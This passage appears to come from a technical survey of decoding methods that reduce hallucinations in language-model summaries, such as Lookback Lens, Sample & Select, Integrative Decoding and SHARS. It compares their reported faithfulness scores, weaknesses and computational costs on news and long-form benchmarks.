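The classifier for this experiment learned from 1,000 CNN/DailyMail summaries by Llama 2 7B, in which GPT-4o had marked the unsupported passages. The test used 1,000 XSum articles, with GPT-4o deciding whether each summary was fully supported:

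| How the decoder chose each continuation | Supported summaries |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, no choice | 49.0% |
| Lookback Lens | 58.6% |
| Classifiers on hidden states, three different layers | 47.5 to 48.9% |
| Entailment model trained on a small set of examples | 44.1% |
| Entailment model trained on about 731,000 examples | 59.0% |

Lookback Lens reduced the number of unsupported summaries from 510 to 414, too large a drop to be chance. It nearly matched an entailment model trained on far more data. The decoders in the middle rows also chose among eight samples but did no better than greedy decoding, so the gain must come from the classifier rather than from having more options.

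In one example, greedy decoding added a $100m figure that was not in the article. The classifier gave low scores to continuations containing invented details, and the decoder avoided them.

The improvement held for other continuation lengths, with 53.2% for four tokens and 57.7% for 16. Each figure comes from a single run. GPT-4o both labelled the training data and graded the results, so the classifier may have learned some of GPT-4o's tendencies. Human readers agreed with 97% of a sample of 70 GPT-4o judgements, but they saw each judgement before giving their own, which may have encouraged agreement.

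Lookback Lens gains 9.6 points over greedy decoding, which is again the baseline. That is larger than any lead Ye and colleagues found for beam search over greedy decoding on XSum, so Lookback Lens may well beat beam search. But the measures differ, and none of these studies compared the two directly.

Newer decoders tested on summaries don't have the model judge its own text. Harary and colleagues' decoder relies on a separate checker. One version of Zhang and colleagues' decoder uses attention, but only to set the bonuses for source words.

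### Moving the classifier to other tasks and models

Classifiers that use lookback ratios transfer to new material better than those that use hidden states. Chuang and colleagues trained both kinds on question answering. On short stretches of other answers, the best hidden-state classifier had an AUROC of 97.4, compared with 87.1 for Lookback Lens, which uses lookback ratios. On summaries, the hidden-state classifier scored only 58.3 and Lookback Lens 66.1, which is still far from reliable. A version of Lookback Lens trained on summaries also raised Llama's accuracy on questions about supplied documents from 71.2% to 74.2%.

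Moving the classifier to another model is harder. Llama 2 13B has 1,600 heads, more than the 7B model from the same family, so Chuang and colleagues fitted a linear formula that converts its ratios into those of the 7B model. The classifier trained on the 7B model then improved the 13B model's XSum summaries by 3.2 points over greedy decoding, a third of the gain on the 7B model.

The heads don't correspond across model families. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) compared Llama 2 7B with Mistral 7B, which has the same number of layers and heads. For the same hallucinated token, the lookback ratios at matching head positions had a correlation of 0.04. When they trained Lookback Lens on five models and tested it on a sixth, its average AUROC was 51.5, barely better than guessing. Matching up similar heads raised this to 57.1, but token probabilities alone did better, at 59.8.

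Bar-Shalom and colleagues' own detector, LEMON, treats the order of the heads within a layer as arbitrary and reached 69.4. It adds 6 to 8% to the running time and can stop a response when a hallucination seems likely. They did not use it to choose between continuations, and stopping a summary mid-sentence would leave the reader with a fragment.

Poor transfer between models is a fairly small obstacle for a developer who can label new examples. Chuang and colleagues paid about $12 to have GPT-4o annotate 1,000 CNN/DailyMail summaries. But the developer needs access to the model's attention weights, which rules out most commercial services.

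The larger drawback is speed, because the model has to write eight continuations for every one it keeps. Scoring the attention takes almost no time. Chuang and colleagues report 20 to 30 seconds per example for the 7B model and 40 to 60 for the 13B model. The decoder also cannot go back if all eight continuations contain the same wrong sum.

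## Selecting by agreement among samples and reviewing drafts in words

Lookback Lens chooses among samples by measuring the model's attention. A simpler check compares the samples with each other and favours details that recur. When the samples are complete drafts, this check requires only their text.

### Why agreement can indicate support

A detail from the article should appear in most samples, because the model reads the same article each time. An invented detail is closer to a guess, which tends to vary between samples. If three of five samples about the climber give the sum as £4,000, one gives £40,000 and one gives £14,000, the two odd figures are probably wrong.

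Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Decoding*, express this idea as a score for a statement $s$, given a set $R$ of sampled responses:

$$f(s) = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{r \in R} P(\text{consistent} \mid s, r)$$

The score is the average probability that a sample supports the statement. The formula doesn't include the source document, so the check can't catch an error that the model makes every time. If an unsupported phrase has a 30% chance of appearing in each sample, at least three of five samples will contain it only 16% of the time. If the chance is 70%, that rises to 84%. Voting removes occasional errors but makes frequent ones more likely to survive. "Africa's highest mountain", a phrase familiar from training, could easily be a frequent error.

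Agreement still measures probability, but it can give a different result from beam search because it counts different wordings of the same fact together. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.25 to one sentence with the wrong sum and 0.15 to each of five sentences that word the correct sum differently. The most probable sentence is wrong, but about three-quarters of random samples will have the correct sum.

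### Sample & Select

Malon and Zhu (2024), in *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses*, apply this idea one sentence at a time. Their method, Sample & Select, works like this:

1. The model writes five versions of the next sentence, using nucleus sampling with $p$ = 0.9.
2. The decoder scores each version by how many of the samples contain each of its words.
3. It gives a score of zero to any version that lacks a subject or a verb.
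4. It adds the version with the highest score to the summary and samples the next sentence from there.
5. If any of the five samples ended the summary at this sentence, it stops after making its choice.

For a sentence $s_i$ with $m_i$ tokens $w_i^1, \dots, w_i^{m_i}$, the score is

$$\text{score}(s_i) = \frac{1}{m_i} \sum_{j=1}^{m_i} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{w_i^j \in s_k\}$$

The inner sum counts the samples that contain a token, including the sentence itself, which adds one to every score and doesn't affect the ranking. With three samples instead of five, and whole words as tokens, the calculation looks like this:

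| Sampled sentence | Samples containing each word | Score |
|---|---|---|
| She raised £4,000 for a hospice. | 3, 3, 2, 3, 2, 2 | 15/6 = 2.50 |
| She raised £4,000 for charity. | 3, 3, 2, 3, 1 | 12/5 = 2.40 |
| She raised £40,000 for a hospice. | 3, 3, 1, 3, 2, 2 | 14/6 = 2.33 |

The first sentence is selected, but the wrong sum lowers the third's score by only 0.17 points because the other words also count towards the score. If the second sentence also gave £40,000, the first and third would swap scores, and the third would be selected despite its wrong sum.

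The score also favours sentences with fewer details. If the second sentence were just "She raised £4,000," it would have the highest score, 2.67. Word order has no effect, so attaching the right words to the wrong event does not lower a sentence's score.

### Results against beam search

Malon and Zhu tested the chat version of Llama 2 13B and the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B on 175 articles from each news dataset. Unlike most experiments with newer models, theirs included beam search, with a beam size of five. SummaC here refers to the version that needs no extra training.

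| | SummaC, beam search | SummaC, Sample & Select | QAFactEval, beam search | QAFactEval, Sample & Select |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CNN/DailyMail** | | | | |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.474 | 0.619 | 0.637 | 0.642 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.447 | 0.505 | 0.608 | 0.557 |
| **XSum** | | | | |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.386 | 0.522 | 0.616 | 0.600 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.420 | 0.474 | 0.621 | 0.559 |

Sample & Select had the higher SummaC score in all four cases, but beam search had the higher QAFactEval score in three. The paper's abstract reports a 30% relative gain in factuality, which matches the SummaC results for Llama. For Mistral, the gain over beam search was about 13%. Sample & Select's ROUGE-1 score was within 0.02 of beam search's in all four cases.

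Crowd workers also rated Llama's summaries of 50 articles, with three ratings for most sentences. These are the percentages of ratings in each category:

| | CNN/DailyMail, beam search | CNN/DailyMail, Sample & Select | XSum, beam search | XSum, Sample & Select |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 69.0 | 74.7 | 73.9 | 74.1 |
| Contradicts the article | 4.1 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Adds unsupported information | 8.5 | 4.6 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
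| Meaningless | 17.4 | 14.7 | 17.1 | 14.5 |
| Wrong pronoun or other error | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.9 |

On XSum, SummaC rose by 35%, but the share of error-free ratings barely changed. Sample & Select added less unsupported information than beam search but contradicted the article more often, so the total for these two categories was 8.6%, compared with 8.5% for beam search. On CNN/DailyMail, the total fell from 12.6% to 8.1%. This improvement is worthwhile if it holds up, but the sample of articles was small.

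The "meaningless" ratings also make the comparison harder to interpret. Llama 2 opened most of its summaries with "Sure!", which raters were instructed to mark as a meaningless sentence. Excluding these ratings, the error-free share on CNN/DailyMail is 83.5% for beam search and 87.6% for Sample & Select. On XSum, it is 89.1% for beam search and 86.7% for Sample & Select.

The metrics disagree partly because SummaC scores sentences in pairs, so it tends to reject a correct sentence that combines facts from several places. At a cutoff of 0.5, it accepted 58.0% of the sentences that most raters considered error-free, while QAFactEval accepted 71.0%. Sample & Select might raise SummaC scores by choosing sentences that stay close to a single line of the article, since words shared by all the samples often come from the article. Malon and Zhu did not test this explanation.

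QAFactEval has a different weakness in that its questions can repeat a summary's false premise. One summary stated that a footballer had missed the Premier League since 2006, but 2006 was the year he missed the World Cup. The metric's question was which league he had missed since 2006. The answering program found "the Premier League" in the article, so the metric did not detect the error. The two metrics predicted the raters' majority verdict about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.82 for SummaC and 0.85 for QAFactEval, so these scores give no reason to trust only the metric that favours Sample & Select.

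### Other ways to choose, and DoLa

Malon and Zhu also tested several other methods for reducing hallucination. These are the results for Llama 2:

| | CNN/DailyMail, SummaC | CNN/DailyMail, QAFactEval | XSum, SummaC | XSum, QAFactEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.447 | 0.595 | 0.356 | 0.580 |
| Nucleus sampling | 0.448 | 0.599 | 0.378 | 0.572 |
| Beam search | 0.474 | 0.637 | 0.386 | 0.616 |
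| Ranking by probability | 0.464 | 0.628 | 0.380 | 0.607 |
| Ranking by entailment | 0.453 | 0.590 | 0.358 | 0.576 |
| DoLa | 0.436 | 0.586 | 0.339 | 0.560 |
| SelfCheckGPT score | 0.550 | 0.640 | 0.425 | 0.585 |
| Sample & Select without restarting | 0.510 | 0.596 | 0.394 | 0.568 |
| Sample & Select | 0.619 | 0.642 | 0.522 | 0.600 |

The two ranking methods choose among whole responses, on the assumption that certainty indicates accuracy. One picks the response with the highest average log probability per token, which is the length-corrected beam-search score with $a$ = 1. The other uses an entailment model to pick the response that agrees most with the others. Neither beat beam search on these metrics, though with Llama, ranking by probability scored about 0.02 higher than beam search on a second version of SummaC.

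SelfCheckGPT detects hallucinations by comparing a text with other samples from the same model. Malon and Zhu used its score to choose each sentence during decoding. They used the simplest version of the score, which penalizes words that are rare in the other samples, because a version based on question answering took 4.5 minutes for one example. With Llama, this method beat beam search on SummaC for both datasets. With Mistral, it did worse than beam search on both metrics. On XSum, human raters found no error in 73.9% of ratings for beam search and 63.8% for the SelfCheckGPT method.

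"Sample & Select without restarting" generates five complete summaries first, then picks one sentence for each position. Its lower scores show that most of the SummaC gain depends on generating each new sentence as a continuation of those already chosen. Without restarting, a later sentence may continue from earlier sentences that the decoder rejected.

DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers) compares layers within the model instead of comparing samples. It predicts the next token from an earlier layer's hidden state and from the final layer, then favours tokens whose scores rise between the two. This is meant to bring out facts that the model adds in its later layers. For these summaries, DoLa scored below greedy decoding on both metrics and both datasets. This makes sense, because a summary doesn't need facts the model recalls from training. DoLa also did little for factual answers from memory.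 In six models tested by Cheng and colleagues, it never improved the main accuracy measures by more than 0.7 points over greedy decoding, and it often lowered them.

### Merging the votes at each token

Sample & Select can only return a sentence that the model has already sampled. Integrative Decoding uses the samples to write new text. The model first generates several responses to the same prompt. The decoder then builds one input per response, containing the prompt, that response and an instruction to answer the prompt again. It processes all the inputs together and chooses the token with the highest total log probability:

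$$\hat{y}_t = \arg\max_{y_t} \sum_{r \in R} \log p(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1},\, [x; r; x])$$

Every input then receives the chosen token, and the process repeats. Suppose that the new summary has reached "The climber raised £" and that two of three earlier drafts gave the correct sum:

| Sum in the earlier draft | Probability of "4,000" | Probability of "40,000" |
|---|---|---|
| £4,000 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| £4,000 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
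| £40,000 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Total log probability | −1.65 | −5.12 |

The correct sum, "4,000", wins easily. However, adding logarithms gives great weight to very low probabilities. If "4,000" had a probability of 0.001 given the third input, its total would fall to −7.35 and "40,000" would win, even though two of the three drafts had the correct sum.

Because the votes come from the model's predictions, two drafts can support the same fact even if they word it differently. In one example, greedy decoding listed five achievements of the computer scientist David Parnas, three of which were false. Integrative Decoding combined four samples, each containing some false information, into a list of five correct achievements.

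Cheng and colleagues tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, on lists of computer scientists' achievements, and on long descriptions from a benchmark called LongFact. None of these tasks involved summaries, and the baseline was greedy decoding. The table gives the percentages of correct statements in the lists and descriptions:

| | Achievements, greedy | Achievements, Integrative Decoding | Descriptions, greedy | Descriptions, Integrative Decoding |
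|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 16.2 | 17.3 | 88.1 | 89.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 26.6 | 42.0 | 90.0 | 92.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.6 | 22.6 | 91.2 | 91.8 |
| Qwen2 7B | 29.1 | 35.5 | 90.0 | 91.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37.2 | 52.4 | 95.7 | 97.1 |
| GLM-4 9B | 28.7 | 36.2 | 87.2 | 89.2 |

On TruthfulQA, the share of truthful answers rose by 3.7 to 10.0 points. The paper also reports a gain of up to 8.5 points on LongFact, but that score rises with the number of facts included as well as their accuracy. The share of correct facts in the descriptions rose by only 0.6 to 2.2 points. That smaller gain may be a better guide to summarization, where most claims are usually correct already.

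More samples generally helped, and accuracy on the achievements task rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples. With four samples, Integrative Decoding took about 11 times as long per token as greedy decoding. A summarizer could use the method without changing the formula, but the inputs would be long because each repeats the prompt, which includes the article.

### Asking the model to compare or revise drafts

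A model can also review its drafts by following a written instruction. In one method that Cheng and colleagues tested, the model reads all its samples in a single prompt and picks the most consistent. It often picked the first one, whatever the others contained. In another, the model reflects on the samples and writes a new answer from the facts in them. For five of the six models, the second method reduced the amount of correct information in the LongFact descriptions, by up to 25.9 points of recall.

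Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, tested this kind of review on summaries. They compared a plain request for a summary with eight reasoning strategies, using GPT-4.1 and 100 documents from each of eight datasets. In their version of self-consistency, the model samples several summaries and a language-model judge, rather than a vote, picks the best by scoring faithfulness, coverage and fluency. In iterative refinement, the model criticizes its summary and rewrites it until the criticism contains a signal to stop. The other strategies included writing a plan, answering questions about the document and extracting key sentences first.

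They also tested three reasoning models, o1, o3 and GPT-5, with the plain request. These are average scores across the datasets, with and without two example summaries in the prompt:

| | No examples, SummaC | No examples, AlignScore | Two examples, SummaC | Two examples, AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, plain request | 34.13 | 72.18 | 35.27 | 57.58 |
| GPT-4.1, self-consistency | 30.96 | 60.03 | 31.44 | 58.22 |
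| GPT-4.1, iterative refinement | 31.65 | 60.13 | 31.10 | 59.51 |
| o1 | 33.71 | 65.70 | 32.44 | 65.35 |
| o3 | 32.83 | 69.63 | 33.27 | 63.42 |
| GPT-5 | 34.50 | 72.86 | 35.92 | 70.04 |

Yuan and Zhang conclude that explicit reasoning strategies improve the quality of summaries but often make them less faithful. Without examples in the prompt, self-consistency raised the average ROUGE score from 19.24 to 19.89 but lowered both consistency scores, SummaC and AlignScore. With two examples, all eight strategies scored lower than the plain request on SummaC but higher on AlignScore. The harm to consistency is therefore less certain than Yuan and Zhang suggest.

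The AlignScores also look unreliable. The scores for chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step, are the same to two decimal places with and without examples, which suggests a copying error. Adding two examples to the plain request lowered its AlignScore by almost 15 points, which is also surprising.

One of the paper's examples shows how an extra step can introduce a mistake. A guide to cutting vegetables recommends pieces two to three inches long for cooking but allows longer ones for eating raw. When the model summarized the guide in parts and then combined the results, the summary applied the cooking length to every piece. The summary from a plain request kept the condition that this length was for cooking.

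Newer models still seem to have the problem. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* compared summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models with summaries by people. Annotators rated the human summaries higher for faithfulness and informativeness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points on a five-point scale. Asking the models to reason step by step or correct their own work did not remove this advantage.

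### Whether more reasoning helps

GPT-5 had the highest averages on both consistency metrics in Yuan and Zhang's experiment. Two raters also gave it the highest faithfulness score, 4.42 out of 5, among the five systems they judged. The lowest was 3.98, for GPT-4.1 with the strategy that extracts key sentences. GPT-5's summaries were also the least concise of the five. GPT-5 differs from GPT-4.1 in more than its use of reasoning, so the comparison can't show that reasoning made the summaries more faithful.

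Varying how much a single model reasons is a better test. On three datasets, Yuan and Zhang found that GPT-5's AlignScore fell as its reasoning setting rose from minimal to high. SummaC fell less, and ROUGE and BERTScore hardly changed. Yuan and Zhang suggest that a model that reasons for longer starts to fill in gaps in the source.

Their results for Gemini 2.5 Flash are less consistent. The budget is the number of tokens the model may use for reasoning, and AlignScore here runs from 0 to 100:

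| Reasoning budget | CNN/DailyMail | Scientific papers | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.16 | 87.79 | 98.86 |
| 256 | 61.56 | 97.61 | 99.40 |
| 1,024 | 52.80 | 74.72 | 98.71 |

A small reasoning budget gave the highest AlignScore on all three datasets. On scientific papers, however, the largest budget gave the highest SummaC score, 53.17 compared with 48.31 without reasoning. Each score comes from one run on 100 documents. The experiment gives little evidence that more reasoning reliably improves consistency, but it doesn't show that all reasoning is harmful.

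### Hallucination rates of reasoning models

Vectara, a company that sells hallucination-detection software, publishes a leaderboard of how often language models hallucinate in summaries. Vectara prompts each model to use only the given passage and not to infer anything. Its own detector then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Refusals to summarize a passage don't count towards a model's hallucination rate.

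In late 2025, Vectara replaced its original set of 1,000 articles with more than 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens. About half of the new articles are complex texts, such as technical manuals. When the new set launched, Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, which can also reason before they answer, all exceeded 10%. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%.

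Reasoning models did well on the older, easier articles. An August 2025 copy of that leaderboard, hosted by Ecosyste.ms, lists a hallucination rate of 0.8% for o3-mini at its high reasoning setting, close to the best score of 0.6%. So reasoning doesn't always lead to a high rate, and the difficulty of the source matters.

The new results could mean that reasoning makes models more likely to add inferences that the prompt forbids, or they could reflect other differences between the models, such as summary length. Vectara's launch results do not compare the same model with and without reasoning, so they can't separate these explanations.

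## Long documents and long outputs

Nearly all the decoding results on summaries come from XSum and CNN/DailyMail, whose articles are far shorter than some of Vectara's newer ones. In a long source, the evidence for a claim is harder to find, both for the summarizer and for any checker. Long summaries are a separate difficulty because more sentences can go wrong and the model continues from whatever it has already written, including any errors.

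*Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) varied the lengths of the source and the summary. For three models, but not for Mistral, faithfulness fell towards the end of the summary, and it fell about as much with a 1,000-token source as with an 8,000-token one. The end became less faithful as the summary grew longer, and its faithfulness score dropped below 0.6 in 45-sentence summaries of an 8,000-token source. Output length therefore seems to reduce faithfulness even when the source is short. Part of the drop may occur because a model that has covered the main points has to move on to minor ones.

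The benchmark in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* goes further in separating the difficulty of long outputs from that of long documents. The model receives a set of short, self-contained statements and must write a long text that adds nothing to them, so it hardly has to search for evidence. Summarization is one of the benchmark's eight tasks.

### How errors add up

Suppose that each sentence in a summary has a 98% chance of being supported, independently of the others. A summary of $k$ sentences is then free of error with probability $0.98^k$, which is 0.90 for 5 sentences, 0.67 for 20 and 0.36 for 50. A check that halved the error rate per sentence would raise the probability for 50 sentences to 0.61.

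Errors in real summaries aren't independent, partly because all the sentences in a summary share a source. If half the documents are easy (99.5% of sentences supported) and half are hard (96.5%), the average is still 98%, but 47% of 50-sentence summaries are error-free instead of 36%, because the errors are concentrated in the summaries of hard documents. But if the error rate rises steadily from 2% in the first sentence to 6% in the fiftieth, only 13% of the summaries are error-free.

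One error can also lead to another. Chakrabarti (2026) measured this in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, using long answers that models wrote from memory. A claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported if it followed an unsupported claim rather than a supported one, and this ratio grew with model size. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, the risk was 29% after a supported claim, which implies about 50% after an unsupported one. At those rates, the effect raises the long-run share of unsupported claims from 29% to about 37%. If the risk after a supported claim were 2%, the same ratio would raise the share only to 2.03%. The number of error-free summaries would not change, because the effect begins only after a first error. It may therefore matter less in summaries than in answers from memory, unless the ratio is much higher where errors are rare.

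Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable in the sense that they deteriorate faster over the course of an answer. On one benchmark, the fitted error rate of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 rose from 11% at the start of an answer to about 28% at the end, while the smallest model's rose from 63% to about 72%. The larger model was far more accurate throughout.

More worrying for self-verification, the warning signs fade after the first unsupported claim in a run. Entropy jumped at that claim but fell by half within a token. Semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, was 28 to 34% lower for the unsupported claims that directly followed, and these were nearly four times as numerous as first claims. Van der Poel and colleagues saw a similar drop inside single hallucinations in news summaries. A decoder that relies on the model's uncertainty is therefore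 most likely to catch the first error, and if it misses that one, the next few will look safer.

### How the cost of checking grows

A language model that processes text from left to right can store its computations for earlier text, so it needs to process a long source only once. Each new token then adds only its own computation, although the model must still attend to everything stored. The table estimates how many tokens the models must process for a source of $m$ tokens and a summary of $n$ tokens. In these estimates, the checker tests six candidates per token, and lookahead completes five.

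| | Tokens processed | $m$ = 600, $n$ = 30 | $m$ = 10,000, $n$ = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | $m + n$ | 630 | 10,500 |
| Second pass without the source | $m + 2n$ | 660 | 11,000 |
| Five complete samples | $m + 5n$ | 750 | 12,500 |
| Checker with stored source | $2m + 7n$ | 1,410 | 23,500 |
| Checker that rereads the source | $m + n + 6n(m + n/2)$ | 111,330 | 30.8 million |
| Lookahead, drafts only | $m + n + 5n^2/2$ | 2,880 | 635,500 |

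Source contrast scales well to long documents because its second pass omits the document. It adds proportionally more time than tokens, since a model processes source tokens in parallel but generates new ones one at a time. In Xu's test, CAD took nearly twice as long as ordinary decoding, but the gap should narrow with a very long source, because only the main pass has to attend to the stored source tokens.

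Storing the computation on the source matters most for a checker. In this example, it cuts the total work by a factor of about 80 for the short text and 1,300 for the long one. But it works only if the checker processes text from left to right and the source comes before the claim. A classifier such as BERT has to reprocess the source for each claim, because the claim affects how the model represents every word of the source. Checking 20 finished sentences instead of 3,000 candidate tokens would limit this reprocessing to about 205,000 tokens. Storage also takes more memory as the source gets longer.

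Lookahead scales worst with output length, because a longer summary needs more drafts and each draft is longer. It was already very slow on news articles. Going from 30 to 500 summary tokens multiplies the number of drafted tokens by almost 280. If each draft stopped at the end of its sentence, at about 25 tokens per sentence, the total drafted in the long example would fall from 625,000 tokens to roughly 31,000.

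The computation for extra samples grows in proportion to the summary's length if each sample stops at the end of a sentence. Malon and Zhu note that Sample & Select could then be as efficient as drawing several ordinary samples. Without that stop, a 20-sentence summary with five samples per step could require generating 1,050 sentences instead of 100, because each sample would run on to the end of the summary. Integrative Decoding has a different problem with long sources. Its inputs can't share the stored computation for the second copy of the prompt when the drafts before it differ. With four drafts and a 10,000-token source, the model would have to process 40,000 extra tokens before starting the final summary.

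### Interrupting the text as it grows

A decoder can check its output at intervals instead of at every token, and repair only the passages that look wrong. *Monitoring Decoding* uses a much larger model to check a smaller model's output, so it isn't strict self-verification. After each block of tokens, the method divides the larger model's probability for each token by the smaller model's. If the smaller model gives "40,000" a probability of 0.6 and the larger model gives it 0.1, the ratio is 0.17. If the weighted average of these ratios is below a threshold, the decoder rebuilds the block token by token, trying two candidate tokens on each path and keeping the three paths with the best ratios.

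Averaging makes a single wrong figure easy to miss. In a block of ten tokens, nine ratios of 1 and one of 0.17 average 0.92. The weights favour early tokens, but in a long text they are almost equal within a block, so they don't make the error much easier to catch.

Chang, Cao and Lin tested the method on TruthfulQA, two sets of trivia questions and the mathematics problems in GSM8K. They compared it with greedy decoding, DoLa and four methods that combine or revise samples, including Integrative Decoding. These are two of the sets of results, in percentages of correct answers:

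| | TriviaQA, greedy | TriviaQA, monitored | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, monitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64.8 | 72.1 | 24.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.4 | 80.8 | 81.4 | 85.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.0 | 64.6 | 60.9 | 79.9 |

The monitors had 27 or 70 billion parameters, roughly 9 to 14 times as many as the writer models. The main comparison doesn't show how well the monitors would have answered alone, so some of the gain may come from the larger model's knowledge. Monitoring took 5.7 times as long per token as greedy decoding, compared with 9.2 times for Integrative Decoding. The experiments included neither beam search nor summaries, and most of the answers were short, so they provide little evidence about long texts.

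*Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling* (Li, Channing and colleagues, 2026) presents Segment-wise Hallucination Rejection Sampling (SHARS), a method designed for long answers. SHARS tests each segment before the model continues and resamples those that fail. It works with any hallucination detector, but Li and colleagues use semantic entropy, so the check needs no outside knowledge.

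According to Papernotes' page on the paper, the detector splits each new sentence into facts, writes questions about each fact, and has the model answer every question several times. If four of five answers give the climber's total as £4,000 and one gives £40,000, the semantic entropy is −(0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2) = 0.50. If all five agree, it is 0. The decoder keeps a sentence if all its facts pass, rewrites it if only some pass, and discards it if none do. It stops writing after a set number of failures in a row.

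Testing facts separately is essential in a long text. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that one entropy value for a whole summary measures overall uncertainty and can't show which claim is wrong.

According to Papernotes, the main test used Qwen3 32B on FActScore, a benchmark of biographies written from memory. (The similarly named metric in the CPMI experiment is unrelated.) SHARS had one setting that favoured information and another that favoured precision:

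| | Prompts answered | Supported facts | Unsupported facts | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 99.5% | 9.7 | 8.8 | 52.4% |
| DoLa | 95.6% | 8.2 | 9.3 | 53.1% |
| Self-Endorse | 91.8% | 8.4 | 4.9 | 63.2% |
| SHARS, information | 92.9% | 11.7 | 4.2 | 73.5% |
| SHARS, precision | 82.4% | 11.1 | 3.1 | 78.4% |

Self-Endorse, the strongest baseline, checks whether claims agree across samples. Abstention explains part of SHARS's lead, though probably less than it did of PINOCCHIO's. Even if the averages cover only answered prompts, the information setting produced about 10.9 supported facts per prompt asked, compared with 9.7 for greedy decoding. Rewriting mixed sentences kept the response rate up. In a separate test where the decoder discarded them all instead, the share of prompts answered fell from 91.8% to 54.4%.

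SHARS takes roughly 10 to 50 times as much computation as greedy decoding. A summarizer could use a simpler version that answers each question from the source and compares the answer with the sentence. This would also catch an error that the model repeats in every sample.

Training can move much of this work out of decoding. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models to label each step of their reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to build the answer from the reliable steps. A search engine supplied the evidence for the training labels, and GPT-5 rewrote the training answers to match. Across five benchmarks of long answers, the first stage of training raised Qwen3 8B's average score, which combines accuracy and helpfulness, from 65.6 to 69.1. A second stage, in which a stronger model corrected Qwen3 8B's predictions, raised the score to 70.6.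 Decoding time fell by up to 37%. These benchmarks have no source documents, so training a summarizer would require new labels for whether the source supports each step.

### Probability and entropy in long answers

Token probabilities and entropy are the signals for deciding when to interrupt decoding that require the least extra computation, because the model computes them anyway. In *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether these signals separate true claims from false ones. They had Llama 3 8B answer 200 LongFact prompts with greedy decoding, split the answers into claims, checked the claims with Google Search, and compared 223 true claims with 223 false ones.

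Qin and colleagues scored claims using the average over all tokens, the one to five least certain tokens, and the least certain 5 to 15%. They then repeated the tests using only tokens related to names and other entities. None of these scores was reliably better than guessing. They suggest that the scores reflect how sure the model is of the wording, so a true claim can look uncertain if there are many ways to phrase it, and a false claim can look certain if it uses a stock phrase.

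Other checks did much better on a larger set of LongFact claims. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on true claims and the accuracy on false ones, so guessing scores 50%:

| Check | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model states a probability that the claim is true | 53.4% |
| Agreement with 20 other samples (SelfCheckGPT) | 69.1% |
| Model answers "True" or "False" | 69.9% |
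| Probe on hidden states | 74.4% |
| Model reasons, then answers "True" or "False" | 74.9% |
| Model fine-tuned to judge claims | 76.1% |
| Fine-tuning with explanations and extra questions | 79.6% |

The paper calls probability and entropy "internal states", but their failure doesn't extend to hidden states. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (2025) also found hidden states highly predictive of whether claims in long text were factual. Its probes performed about as well as methods that compare several samples, with up to 100 times less computing. This supports DSVD's probe-based rollback more than it supports an entropy threshold.

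Qin and colleagues did not study faithfulness to a source, and there are reasons to expect a different result on summaries. When the article says £4,000, a model about to write £40,000 has the correct figure in its input, so its probabilities may be visibly split between the two. Van der Poel and colleagues' finding that entropy rises at the start of hallucinations also suggests this, but the rise covered a single token, and averaging over a whole claim could hide it. The problem of wording also remains. Entropy therefore looks more useful for choosing where to run a better check than for deciding whether a claim is supported.

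Measuring attention to the source avoids the problem of wording, but the result depends on the summary's length. Suppose a head always gives 60% of its attention to a 10,000-token source and 40% to the summary so far. The lookback ratio is 0.0015 when the summary has ten tokens and 0.07 when it has 500, because the same 40% is spread over more tokens. A Lookback Lens classifier trained on short news summaries could treat this change as a change in faithfulness, so it would probably need retraining on long summaries.

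### Feedback on a finished draft

The alternative is to let the model finish and then tell it what to correct. *LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with questions about both the summary and the source, as in QuestEval. A language model writes 4 to 10 questions about the summary and 6 to 12 about the source. The feedback gives the correct answer wherever the summary and the source disagree, and lists the source questions that the summary leaves unanswered. The model then revises the draft and can repeat the cycle.

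For $q$ questions about the summary, the consistency score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q} \mathbb{1}\{s_i > 0.6\}\; s_i$$

where $s_i$ is the similarity between the summary's answer to question $i$ and the source's. An answer with a similarity of 0.6 or less earns nothing. The refinement experiment measured similarity by shared words, with these results:

| | All summaries, before | All summaries, after | Low-scoring summaries, before | Low-scoring summaries, after |
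|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 0.820 | 0.875 | 0.582 | 0.858 |
| CNN | 0.757 | 0.807 | 0.561 | 0.762 |
| Daily Mail | 0.785 | 0.786 | 0.566 | 0.766 |
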